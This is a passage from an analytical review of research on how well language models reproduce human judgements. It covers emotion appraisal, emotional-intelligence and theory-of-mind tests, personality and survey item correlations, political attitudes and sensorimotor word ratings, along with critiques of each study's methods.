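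Such a model would also fail to reproduce disagreement among people. To test for this, Gandhi and colleagues sampled 20 answers from each model and compared their spread with the spread of people's answers. The models came closer to people than an even split among the options would have, and the researchers concluded that models can represent the full range of human responses. But when most people agree, even a model that always gives the same answer can come closer than an even split. On a question with two options, it does so whenever more than 75% of people choose that answer. The models did best on outcomes, where agreement among people reached 92%, so this comparison is weak evidence that they reproduce human disagreement.

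Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with people by about 7 percentage points on average. On goals like Amy's, GPT-4's agreement rose from 71% to 89%. Models that reason better might therefore match people more closely.

The theory predicted people's answers poorly. For feelings in the safety stories, people agreed with one another 69% of the time, but their most common answer matched the theory's prediction only 41% of the time. This makes it hard to interpret studies that use the theory as the answer key. For example, *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports that models inferred emotions mainly from the outcome and its fairness, and made little use of who was accountable. This departs from appraisal theory, but people may depart from it too.

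### Emotional-intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five published tests that have right and wrong answers. One item reads, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The test-taker chooses which emotion Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

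The human figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, which had samples of 112 to 200 people, many of them students. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the tests to new participants for another part of their project, and these participants did somewhat better on most of the tests. They took short versions of two tests, so those figures are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Models | People, original samples | People, new samples |
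|---|---|---|---|
| Best action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 69% (short version) |
| What someone feels | 78% | 60% | 63% (short version) |
| Which two emotions someone feels | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Handling one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Handling other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The models still outscore the new samples on every test, but the gaps are largest on the two workplace tests, which ask people what they themselves would think or do. In one item, a boss complains that the respondent neglected other work while finishing an important project. People who admit they would conclude that the boss is always unfair lose points, even if they know a calmer response would be wiser. A model has no workplace habits of its own to report, so it can choose the response that advice columns recommend. Part of the gap may therefore arise because people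 report what they would do even when they know a better response.

The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, and the models have presumably read a lot of expert writing and theory. They may also have seen the tests, since the full item lists for three of the five are online. Memorization probably doesn't explain all of their performance, because their highest average score was on a test whose items are under copyright, though copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

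Items that more people got right also tended to be easier for the models, but the correlation was only 0.46. The six models agreed with one another much more closely (0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), so averaging over them gives less independent information than averaging over six people would.

Schlegel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Across 467 participants, average scores were 63% on the new versions and 62% on the originals, so they were about equally difficult overall, but the difficulty of some tests changed greatly. People scored 93% on GPT-4's version of the first test in the table and 69% on the original, while its version of the third was much harder than the original. GPT-4's stories were plausible but slightly less varied than those psychologists had written. When participants sorted the stories by content, they made an average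 of 6.4 piles for GPT-4's stories and 6.9 for the originals.

### Learning about beliefs from language

The false-belief task tests whether someone can predict what a person who is wrong about the facts will do. In one version, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, another character moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. The reader knows where the book is, but should predict that Sean will look in the box. In the true-belief version, Sean watches the other character move the book before he leaves, so he should look in the basket.

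Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from hearing people talk about what others think and know. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to test how much of this ability a learner could gain from exposure to language alone. They wrote 12 new stories like Sean's and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as which location came first. Each human participant read one version and completed a sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". For GPT-3, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two locations.

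GPT-3 favoured the correct location 74.5% of the time, and people named it 82.7% of the time. The human figure covers 613 of the 1,156 people who took part. Most of the others were excluded because they failed to say correctly where the object was at the beginning and end of the story. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, including people who failed those checks, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The size of the human lead therefore depends on the exclusions. They seem reasonable, since most wrong answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests that these people weren't paying attention.

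Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for people's answers. They first predicted each participant's answer from those probabilities and from features of the story's wording. Then they added whether the character had seen the object move. This improved the predictions considerably, so GPT-3's probabilities only partly captured how people used the character's knowledge.

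This version of GPT-3 was an imperfect test of what language alone can teach, because OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions. The corresponding base model chose the correct location 60.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the tuned version on the same measure, so some of the skill may have come from the additional training.

A larger study suggests that the additional training isn't essential. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same stories to 41 models with public weights. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, including the base version, did best, with 74.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, while instruction training had no clear effect. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character had seen, and average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing.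 None of the models could fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

People were more likely to choose the original location when the final sentence used "thinks" than when it described the character going to look for the object, and the models did account for this difference. The size of the effect varied between models, and the human effect fell near the middle of their range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "he thinks that" when he may be wrong, so a reader could learn from this usage to suspect an error. Working out what Sean knows may also require keeping track of the situation, which could be harder to learn from patterns of usage.

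Even a perfect score by a language model would not show that children learn the way it does. By the age of ten, a child has heard perhaps 30 to 110 million words, while GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion. But children hear words from people they can see and interact with, which may help them learn more from each word.

The task also requires some attention to the order of events, since it matters whether Sean left before or after the book moved. But the stories tell events in the order they happened, and "while he is away" states the crucial fact directly. Readers don't have to reconstruct the sequence, as they do in the story where Anna moves out because she "had found" the letters. The calendar questions from Bhatia and colleagues don't require this reconstruction either, although GPT-4o answered only 54% of the English ones correctly.

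### Small changes to familiar stories

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children, and suggested that it might have a theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by changing the stories. In the original, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when he specified that Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn.

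Even an extra space in the prompt could change the result. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate". Ullman had reported the opposite in an earlier version of his paper, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers 100 simple multiplication questions but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorized the answers instead of learning to multiply. GPT-3.5 might similarly have learned that characters in this kind of story expect whatever is written on the label. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a reply to Kosinski, Pang and colleagues recommend that researchers follow the practice of animal studies and try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before they credit a language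 model with understanding another's mind.

The simplest explanation for a model's high score is that the test was in its training data. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published tasks. Using new stories partly solves this problem. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) wrote new versions of the published items in their tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals. Both people and models answered nearly every standard false-belief question correctly, including the new ones.

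But a model could pass new stories with the old plot by learning a rule such as "someone was away, so choose the original location." Ullman's changes are a better test of whether a model has memorized the plot, because they keep the familiar plot but give the character another way to learn the truth. In one, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move John's cat from the basket to the box, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket.

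Ullman assumed that these changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people as well as to the models. The GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed on half of the stories, so failing them doesn't show that someone lacks a theory of mind. People may have read carelessly or relied on the familiar plot, as the models may have done. Some of the stories are also confusing. In one, Mark moves the cat himself, but the story then states that neither he nor John knows what happened in the room while they were away.

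### When caution looks like ignorance

Strachan and colleagues compared the models with people on a wider set of tests, with 1,907 participants across all their experiments. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony and hints, and at explaining why characters in stories say things they don't literally mean. It did worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend, Lisa, comes round and calls them horrible. The correct answer is that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new.

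GPT-4 identified that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew, which is true. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It therefore scored low on the original question because it avoided committing to an answer, not because it couldn't infer what Lisa probably knew.

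Llama 2 70B, by contrast, outscored people on the original question, but the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could get full marks by always saying so. The researchers wrote further stories in which the remark implied that the speaker knew, or gave no clue either way, and tested them on 900 new participants. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to suit the story. Llama's answers did not differ between stories that implied the speaker knew and stories that gave no clue. When there was no clue, GPT-4 still said it was unsure more often than people did, in 42 of 90 answers compared with 28 of 303.

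Strachan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's caution to post-training meant to stop it from making unfounded claims. This is plausible, but they could not compare GPT-4 with its base version to test it. If they are right, post-training can lower a score without removing the ability the test is meant to measure. It might also raise scores on emotional-intelligence tests by teaching a model to prefer tactful answers. Either effect would make a chatbot's score a poor measure of what it had learned about people from text.

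The faux pas test requires some social knowledge, since a reader has to know that people don't like hearing their new curtains insulted. But the story states that Lisa is Jill's best friend, so the test doesn't measure the ability to tell from the way two people talk whether they are friends, rivals or siblings. We often have to do this when we overhear a conversation.

### Which results have changed

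Some failures disappeared within one generation of models. GPT-3.5 was worse than people at recognizing irony, but GPT-4 was better than people. Trott and colleagues found in 2022 that only the largest versions of GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, did well on their test stories. By 2026, a model with 13 billion parameters could match the best of those versions.

Tests of more complicated beliefs also no longer reliably distinguish models from people. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used handwritten questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and exceeded it on questions with six levels. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

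The failures on altered stories lasted longer, and GPT-4 still did poorly on them in late 2023. Ullman expected newer systems to overturn particular failures, and compared testing them to the punishment of the Danaids in Greek myth, who must forever fill a leaking basin. He also argued that we can reasonably doubt that a machine has a theory of mind even if it passes every test, because we judge minds partly by how they arrive at their answers. Tracing how a model looks up a character's belief, as Prakash and colleagues did, is more informative on that question than another high score.

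The 8-point gap between people and the best models on Sean's story may not last. Trott and colleagues left the leading commercial models out of their 2026 study and think those models might do better. But the companies disclose little about how they trained them, so we could not infer from a perfect score how much a learner can get from language alone.

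## Predicting questionnaire answers from their wording

Unlike these tests, which use invented characters, personality questionnaires collect answers from real people. When enough people answer the same questions, the correlations between their answers show which traits tend to go together. A language model that could predict these correlations would have recovered something about real people, or at least about how they describe themselves.

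### Traits as words

Many personality questionnaires grew out of the lexical hypothesis, which dates back to Francis Galton in 1884. It holds that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most, so the vocabulary of traits should reflect the structure of personality. To find that structure, psychologists choose a set of adjectives, ask people to rate themselves or others on each one, and look for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. Allport and Odbert listed almost 18,000 English terms for personality in 1936, too many for anyone to rate, so later researchers mostly used a few hundred. The best-known result is the Big Five: Agreeableness, Extraversion, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) and Openness, which some researchers call Intellect.

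If the structure is in the vocabulary, a model that has learned how people use trait words might recover it without any ratings. Cutler and Condon (2022) tested this in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, using 435 adjectives from an earlier study of the Big Five and DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that had learned to fill in missing words. They put each adjective into a sentence with two blanks, such as "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and generous personality" for "generous". They then averaged the model's activations at the two blanks, which gave each adjective a list of 1,024 numbers. Two adjectives get similar lists if the model expects similar words to accompany them.

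Cutler and Condon then correlated the lists for every pair of adjectives and compared the results with those from 899 sets of human ratings. The signs matched for 75% of the 94,395 pairs. Most of the mismatches involved survey correlations too weak to distinguish from zero. In 4.5% of all pairs, the survey correlation was statistically significant and the model's had the opposite sign. Cutler and Condon later describe this as agreement on about 96% of the significant correlations, but that figure is too high. More than half of the survey correlations were not significant, so agreement on the significant ones can't have been higher than about 91%.

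The first principal component of the model's data had words like "amiable", "sincere" and "kind" at one end and resembled Agreeableness. The second separated "impetuous" and "excitable" from "sedate" and "reserved", much as Extraversion does. The third separated "exacting" and "strict" from "lax" and "gullible", which is roughly Conscientiousness. On a measure where 1 means two components are identical, these three matched the survey's first three at 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Under Cutler and Condon's guideline, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, so only the first match reaches that level.

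Neuroticism and Openness did not appear as separate components. The model's fourth component mixed "emotional" with "philosophical", and its fifth was small and hard to interpret. Changing the sentence didn't produce two more clear components, and none of the 18 models that Cutler and Condon tried recovered either trait. Their main model had some extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its recovery of the first three components probably doesn't depend on that training, because versions without it did about as well.

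Neuroticism and Openness were also the weakest of the five in the human ratings. Cutler and Condon conclude that the case for counting them among the most basic dimensions of personality is weaker than it seemed, though they still regard both as well-established traits. But the model may have been sorting the adjectives by their general meaning. "Intelligent" scored almost as high as "kind" on the first component, and although kind people needn't be intelligent, both words are compliments. The three components also look a lot like valence, arousal and dominance, which Osgood found for words of many kinds. They may therefore reflect how English speakers evaluate things in general as well as how people differ.

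The same doubt applies to the human ratings. Cutler and Condon think that most of what raters have in common reflects the meanings of the adjectives, and they see this as support for the lexical hypothesis. In the 1970s, D'Andrade, Shweder and others argued that people's ratings largely reflect which words they think belong together, rather than the psychology of the person being rated.

### From adjectives to sentences

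Most questionnaires now use short statements, called items, and average the answers to several items to get a score on a scale. *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text alone* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) presents SurveyBot3000, a model that predicts how such answers correlate. Hommel and Arslan started with a small language model that turns each sentence into an embedding, then fine-tuned it on human response data so that the similarity between two items' embeddings would match the correlation between people's answers to them.

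They tested it in a registered report, for which reviewers approve the plan before data collection so that researchers can't adjust the analysis to suit the results. *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items* (Vuorre, 2025) reports that 450 new participants answered the questions. The table gives the correlation between the model's predictions and the human figures. Reliability here means how consistent the answers to a scale's items are with one another.

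| What the model predicted | Pilot study | Registered study with new items |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Reliability of scales | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The predictions are better for scales partly because averaging over several items cancels some of the errors. For single items, the predicted correlation was off by an average of 0.17, which is a lot when many real correlations are no larger. Hommel and Arslan recommend using the predictions to guide research, then checking them with human data.

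Because of the fine-tuning, "text alone" in their title describes only the model's input at prediction time. Models that never trained on people's answers do worse. *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science* compared the similarity of personality items with the strength of the correlations between people's answers, ignoring their sign. The agreement was 0.14 for a small model and 0.39 for a much larger one. The datasets differ, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.59 is only a rough guide to how much training on human answers helped.

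Hommel and Arslan originally wrote that their predictions relied only on the meaning of the items. A reviewer, Zak Hussain, objected that the model they started from might have been trained on online studies in which the items appeared together. Hommel and Arslan then searched its training data for leaked material. Hussain also pointed out that such models encode more than meaning, since their representations can predict how long people take to read a sentence.

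General chatbots can make similar predictions without fine-tuning on a particular set of questionnaires. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (2025), Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialized model called PersonalityMap estimate correlations between items. An earlier version, *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024), gives the example pair "I seek to influence others" and "I enjoy interactions less than others". All the models did better than the vast majority of laypeople and of academic experts. The models therefore drew on more than a typical person's intuitions about personality, and may have used published personality research.

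### Monday and Tuesday

Anyone who strongly agrees that today is Monday should also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Answers to these two statements would correlate almost perfectly in a survey, but the correlation would show only that respondents know the days of the week. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, suspect that much survey research reports correlations of this kind. For example, people who agree with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", because the statements overlap in meaning. They call this the semantic theory of survey response. If they are right, a model could predict correlations between questionnaire answers from the meaning of the statements, without any information about minds.

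*Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that the theory concerns the relations between answers, not how high or low the answers are. It therefore does not address whether a person likes their job. According to the theory, once someone has answered the first question, their answers to related questions can no longer vary independently.

Arnulf and colleagues measured the similarity of survey items with two older methods. The first, latent semantic analysis (LSA), was trained on American newspapers, business magazines and press releases. Louwerse and colleagues used the same method to put presidents in order. The second used WordNet, a database in which linguists had recorded how words are related. The table shows how much of the variation in item correlations these similarities explained. The last column also takes into account which scale each item belongs to.

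| Questionnaire | Respondents | Explained by similarity | Also using scale membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, at a financial company | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work, at a research agency | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership, commitment and work, in the Norwegian armed forces | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Big Five personality test, business students | 5,332 | 0.4% | not reported |

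The respondents were in Norway and answered at least some of the questionnaires in Norwegian, so the figures for workplace surveys can't depend only on the quirks of English phrasing. However, neither technique can reliably tell a statement from its negation. Both rate "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so for the first questionnaire Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide which pairs should correlate negatively. They were right about 255 of the 264 negative correlations, but part of the 79% therefore came from their knowledge of leadership and not from the wording.

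They also emphasize that their fuller analysis, which included scale membership, matched the average correlations between scales exactly. But an analysis that fits a separate adjustment for each pair of scales will reproduce their averages whatever the items mean, so the column for similarity alone is the better test of the theory.

A deeper problem is that LSA's similarity scores reflect more than the meanings of words. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered a rough map of US cities from how often the cities' names appeared together, although the distance between two cities is not part of what their names mean. Newspapers may likewise use similar language about good managers and contented staff because the two often go together in offices. In *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) found that business magazines best explained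 the items about leadership, press releases those about organizational results, and ordinary newspapers those about motivation. The measured similarity thus depends on what a community writes about a subject, which may partly reflect facts about that subject.

The personality test was an exception. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because personality scales often deliberately include items that are not synonyms. Four years later, Arnulf still thought personality tests were the only questionnaires for which the survey method worked, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *What do surveys actually reveal* (2018).

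Newer models have made that exception harder to defend. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* used language models to find the three items closest in meaning to each item in a Big Five questionnaire. In 82% of cases, one of the three was the item whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the original item. For a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, the figure was 95%. The older methods may therefore have failed on personality because they were crude. *What are we really measuring?* treats such evidence as a challenge to the whole practice of inferring psychological traits from patterns of answers.

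But success with personality items doesn't by itself favour the semantic theory. A newer model could be better at recognizing that two statements mean the same thing, or it could have learned more about people. To separate these explanations, researchers need pairs of statements that correlate for reasons other than their meaning. "I worry a lot" and "I am often anxious" are close to synonyms, so their correlation mostly shows that respondents understand English. "I worry a lot" and "I sleep badly" describe different things, so if the answers correlate, it may be because worry keeps people awake. *SEMbeddings* lists social, environmental and genetic influences among the causes of correlated answers that researchers cannot detect directly from similarity in meaning.

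### From twenty answers to nine other scales

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, tried to go beyond matching similar wording by using people's answers to one questionnaire to predict their answers to others. The 816 participants, all in China, had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine other scales, including measures of stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The researchers gave language models one person's 20 Big Five answers, with no examples from other participants, and had the models answer the nine other scales as that person.

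The researchers then calculated how the scales correlated with one another in the models' answers and compared this with the pattern in people's answers. The published abstract gives an R² above 0.88, and the preprint gives one above 0.89. For Gemini 2.5 it was 0.92, or 0.91 for correlations among the nine scales without the Big Five. A simpler method, which weighted each of the 20 answers by how similar its item was to the item being predicted, reached only 0.52.

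That difference is some evidence against the semantic theory. If similar wording were all that mattered, the simpler method should have done nearly as well. But that method used only one measure of similarity, and a better one might narrow the gap. Some of the questionnaires also overlap in content. The Big Five items include "You have frequent mood swings", which is close to what an anxiety scale measures.

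The models were also much better at reproducing the overall pattern than at predicting individuals. When five models were given a person's 20 answers, the average correlation between their predicted scores and the real ones ranged from 0.37 to 0.44. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation in people's real scores. The errors are partly due to the limited information in 20 answers, and Liu and colleagues report that algorithms trained on the human data did only somewhat better.

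All the language models exaggerated the correlations. A difference between two correlations in people's answers was about 1.4 times as large in Gemini's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models act as idealized participants who answer without the noise in human responses. In support of this, they found that correlations were stronger among 309 people who had passed attention checks, but only by a factor of 1.08.

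Most of the exaggeration may arise simply because the predictions leave out other influences on the answers. Suppose stress correlates with Neuroticism at 0.5 because it also depends on things like debts and deadlines. A model that receives only the Neuroticism score, and always applies the same rule to it, will produce stress scores that correlate perfectly with Neuroticism. An ordinary regression would do the same. Liu and colleagues found that a regression trained on their data also exaggerated the correlations, by a factor of 1.55 when they added a little random noise to its predictions and 1.12 when they added more. A model can therefore exaggerate the correlations without any special insight into personality.

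Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, often beginning with a short character sketch, such as someone "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative". The models did almost as well when they received only the sketch instead of the 20 answers. For Claude, the average correlation with people's real scores was 0.40 with the sketch and 0.44 with the answers. A few trait words therefore contained most of the information the models could use, as we would expect from the lexical hypothesis.

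The models could have learned about such a person from ordinary descriptions of worriers or from psychology journals, which have published many studies of Neuroticism and stress. They have certainly learned what a questionnaire looks like. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 received an oven manual and still produced items resembling a personality test. Liu and colleagues' models were also post-trained chatbots, which usually learn from more than text.

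### Guns and the climate

Political opinions are a clearer test, because people's views on different subjects often go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025), 376 American adults rated their agreement with 64 statements. Those who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58). Neither view implies the other, and someone who knew only what the words mean would have no reason to expect the connection.

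Ma and Powell told GPT-4o how someone had answered one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They did this with all five possible answers and every pair of statements, then calculated a correlation for each pair. These correlations agreed with the human ones at 0.77. Many were close to 1 or −1, whereas the human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, so GPT-4o exaggerated the strength of the correlations here too.

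For pairs with little similarity in wording, as measured by another OpenAI model, the agreement was still 0.72, based on the ranks of the correlations. Under the semantic theory, we would expect a much larger drop. This is the best evidence here that a language model can predict how people's answers correlate without relying on overlap in meaning.

Similar wording still helped a little. Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict each of the 376 participants' answers from eight of that person's other answers. It chose the right option out of five 45.2% of the time when the eight statements were similar to the target and 41.9% when they were dissimilar, compared with 29.4% for chance. Algorithms trained on the human data reached 49.6% and 45.5%, so the similar statements were more informative. For the 14 of 64 targets where the trained algorithms did better with dissimilar statements, GPT-4o also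 did slightly better with them (42.2% against 40.8%). However, GPT-4o didn't have to identify which opinions would be informative, because the researchers had chosen the dissimilar statements for their strong correlations with the target in the human data.

Ma and Powell also report that GPT-4o tended to overestimate correlations that were weaker than the similarity of the wording would suggest, and underestimate those that were stronger. They interpret this as a bias towards similarity. Any imperfect predictor would show some of this pattern, because unusually low values are easier to overestimate and unusually high ones easier to underestimate.

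GPT-4o could have learned that views on guns and the climate go together from people arguing online, from news coverage of the two main American parties, or from published polls. Learning it from the arguments would be the most interesting, because nobody would have had to state the connection. The experiment can't distinguish between these sources. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o represents why someone holds both views, since it could predict one from the other just by knowing which party each view belongs to.

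## What text leaves out, and whose psychology it records

Americans argue about guns and the climate in public, so text contains a great deal of information about how those opinions go together. Hardly anyone writes about how their shoulders move when they hug a friend. A language model trained on text should therefore learn more about people's politics than about their movements. Feelings fall in between, because people often write about what made them angry and what they did about it, but less often about what their bodies were doing at the time.

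### Emotion, the senses and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The human ratings came from two existing datasets that share 4,442 words. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as valence, arousal and how easy it is to imagine what the word refers to. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The senses include interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, such as hunger or a racing heart.

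When the researchers asked about the senses and the body, the model kept answering that it had no body, so they instead asked how much humans experience each thing. The models were therefore estimating what people in general would say, whereas the human participants had rated their own experience.

For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases where they found no clear sign of lower agreement.

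| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and other general qualities | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence but only 0.64 for arousal. Two sets of human arousal norms correlated at only 0.62, so inconsistent human ratings may again be partly responsible. The 0.64 result isn't secure, since GPT-4's correlation with the second set was 0.43.

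Xu, Peng and colleagues class valence and arousal as "non-sensorimotor" because the questions don't mention a particular sense, but they point out that this doesn't make feelings independent of the body. Interoception is the scale closest to the bodily side of emotion, and the models differed widely on it. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 1.84 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, compared with a difference of 0.11 for GPT-4.

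The researchers think images explain much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, because they understand that, of the two, only GPT-4 was trained on images. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision in people's ratings, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement. The figure was 26% for Gemini and PaLM. However, the models in each pair also differ in other ways, most of which the companies haven't disclosed. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text could be responsible for much of the improvement.

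*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual things are had almost no relation to people's (−0.08), even though the model can process images. The researchers then fine-tuned it on human sensory and movement ratings for 2,358 English words. On a separate set of words, the similarity between the model's overall arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch sensory ratings alone raised this similarity to 0.58 in English and even improved the model's movement ratings.

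A few thousand ratings can't have taught the model what thousands of other things look, sound and feel like. It must have already learned a good deal about them, and the training probably taught it to express this as ratings. A version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings improved much less, which supports this explanation. The study suggests that a model's poor ratings can underestimate what it has learned, but the improved ratings no longer come from text alone.

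### Rating a word and describing it

Rating scales also cue a model about what to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues removed this cue by repeating, with models, two studies in which people listed whatever came to mind for a word. In the first, 21 models each gave four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. For "art", an answer of "painting" would fall in the first category and "awe" in the second.

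For each word, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of 0.375 over the four categories. Newer and more capable models did worse. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.26. The estimated correlation between two groups of people is 0.97. In the second study, which used 236 other abstract words, the best model reached 0.36, and the estimate for two groups of people was 0.91.

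In the first study, the leading models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned inner states and emotions less often. Yet when the researchers asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion and morality, the best average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76. The paper estimates the human ceiling at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models were either somewhat below the ceiling or close to it. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognize a concept's emotional and sensory sides when asked, but don't draw on them as people do when describing it freely.

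The gap is too large and consistent to dismiss, but its size is hard to interpret. The models in the first study received English translations of German nouns. The human ceiling comes from comparing the averages of whole groups, whereas running one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times. The models also did poorly with concrete words (the best reached 0.53, compared with at least 0.92 for humans), so the gap isn't specific to abstract concepts, as the researchers suggest.

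They attribute the gap partly to training on text prediction and expect that more such training won't help. However, all 21 models were post-trained, which could also explain the gap. An assistant that has learned to give clear, impersonal answers might define "grief" when a person would remember a funeral. Running the same test on base models would help separate the two explanations.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the base version of Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects and used its activations to predict people's judgements. The predictions correlated with human ratings at more than 0.5 on 48 of 52 scales, such as how fast different animals are. The researchers also used the activations to choose the odd one out of three objects, a task people had done with pictures. The model matched people's choices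 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with each other, no method could exceed about 68%. The model did worst when people relied on colour or texture.

Recent models rate sensory qualities much as people do but still have trouble rating movement. On Chlapanis and colleagues' scales, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for the senses and 0.12 for movement. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.39. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that such a difference could arise because people describe their movements less often than what they see and hear, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

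### Learning about appearance from language

Studying people born blind can show how much language conveys about something the learner has never perceived. They have bodies and can ask questions, unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. But they can't touch or hear a colour, so what they know about it must come mostly from other people.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, tasks that included ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, though they differed in some of their judgements of size. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted participants thought elephants and rhinos were larger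 than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants thought bears were larger than cows.

Colour was also the quality that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur without being told. In *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (Medical Xpress, 2019), one of the researchers said that people in cities don't need to know about wild animals, but that lions and elephants are part of a culture that blind people share.

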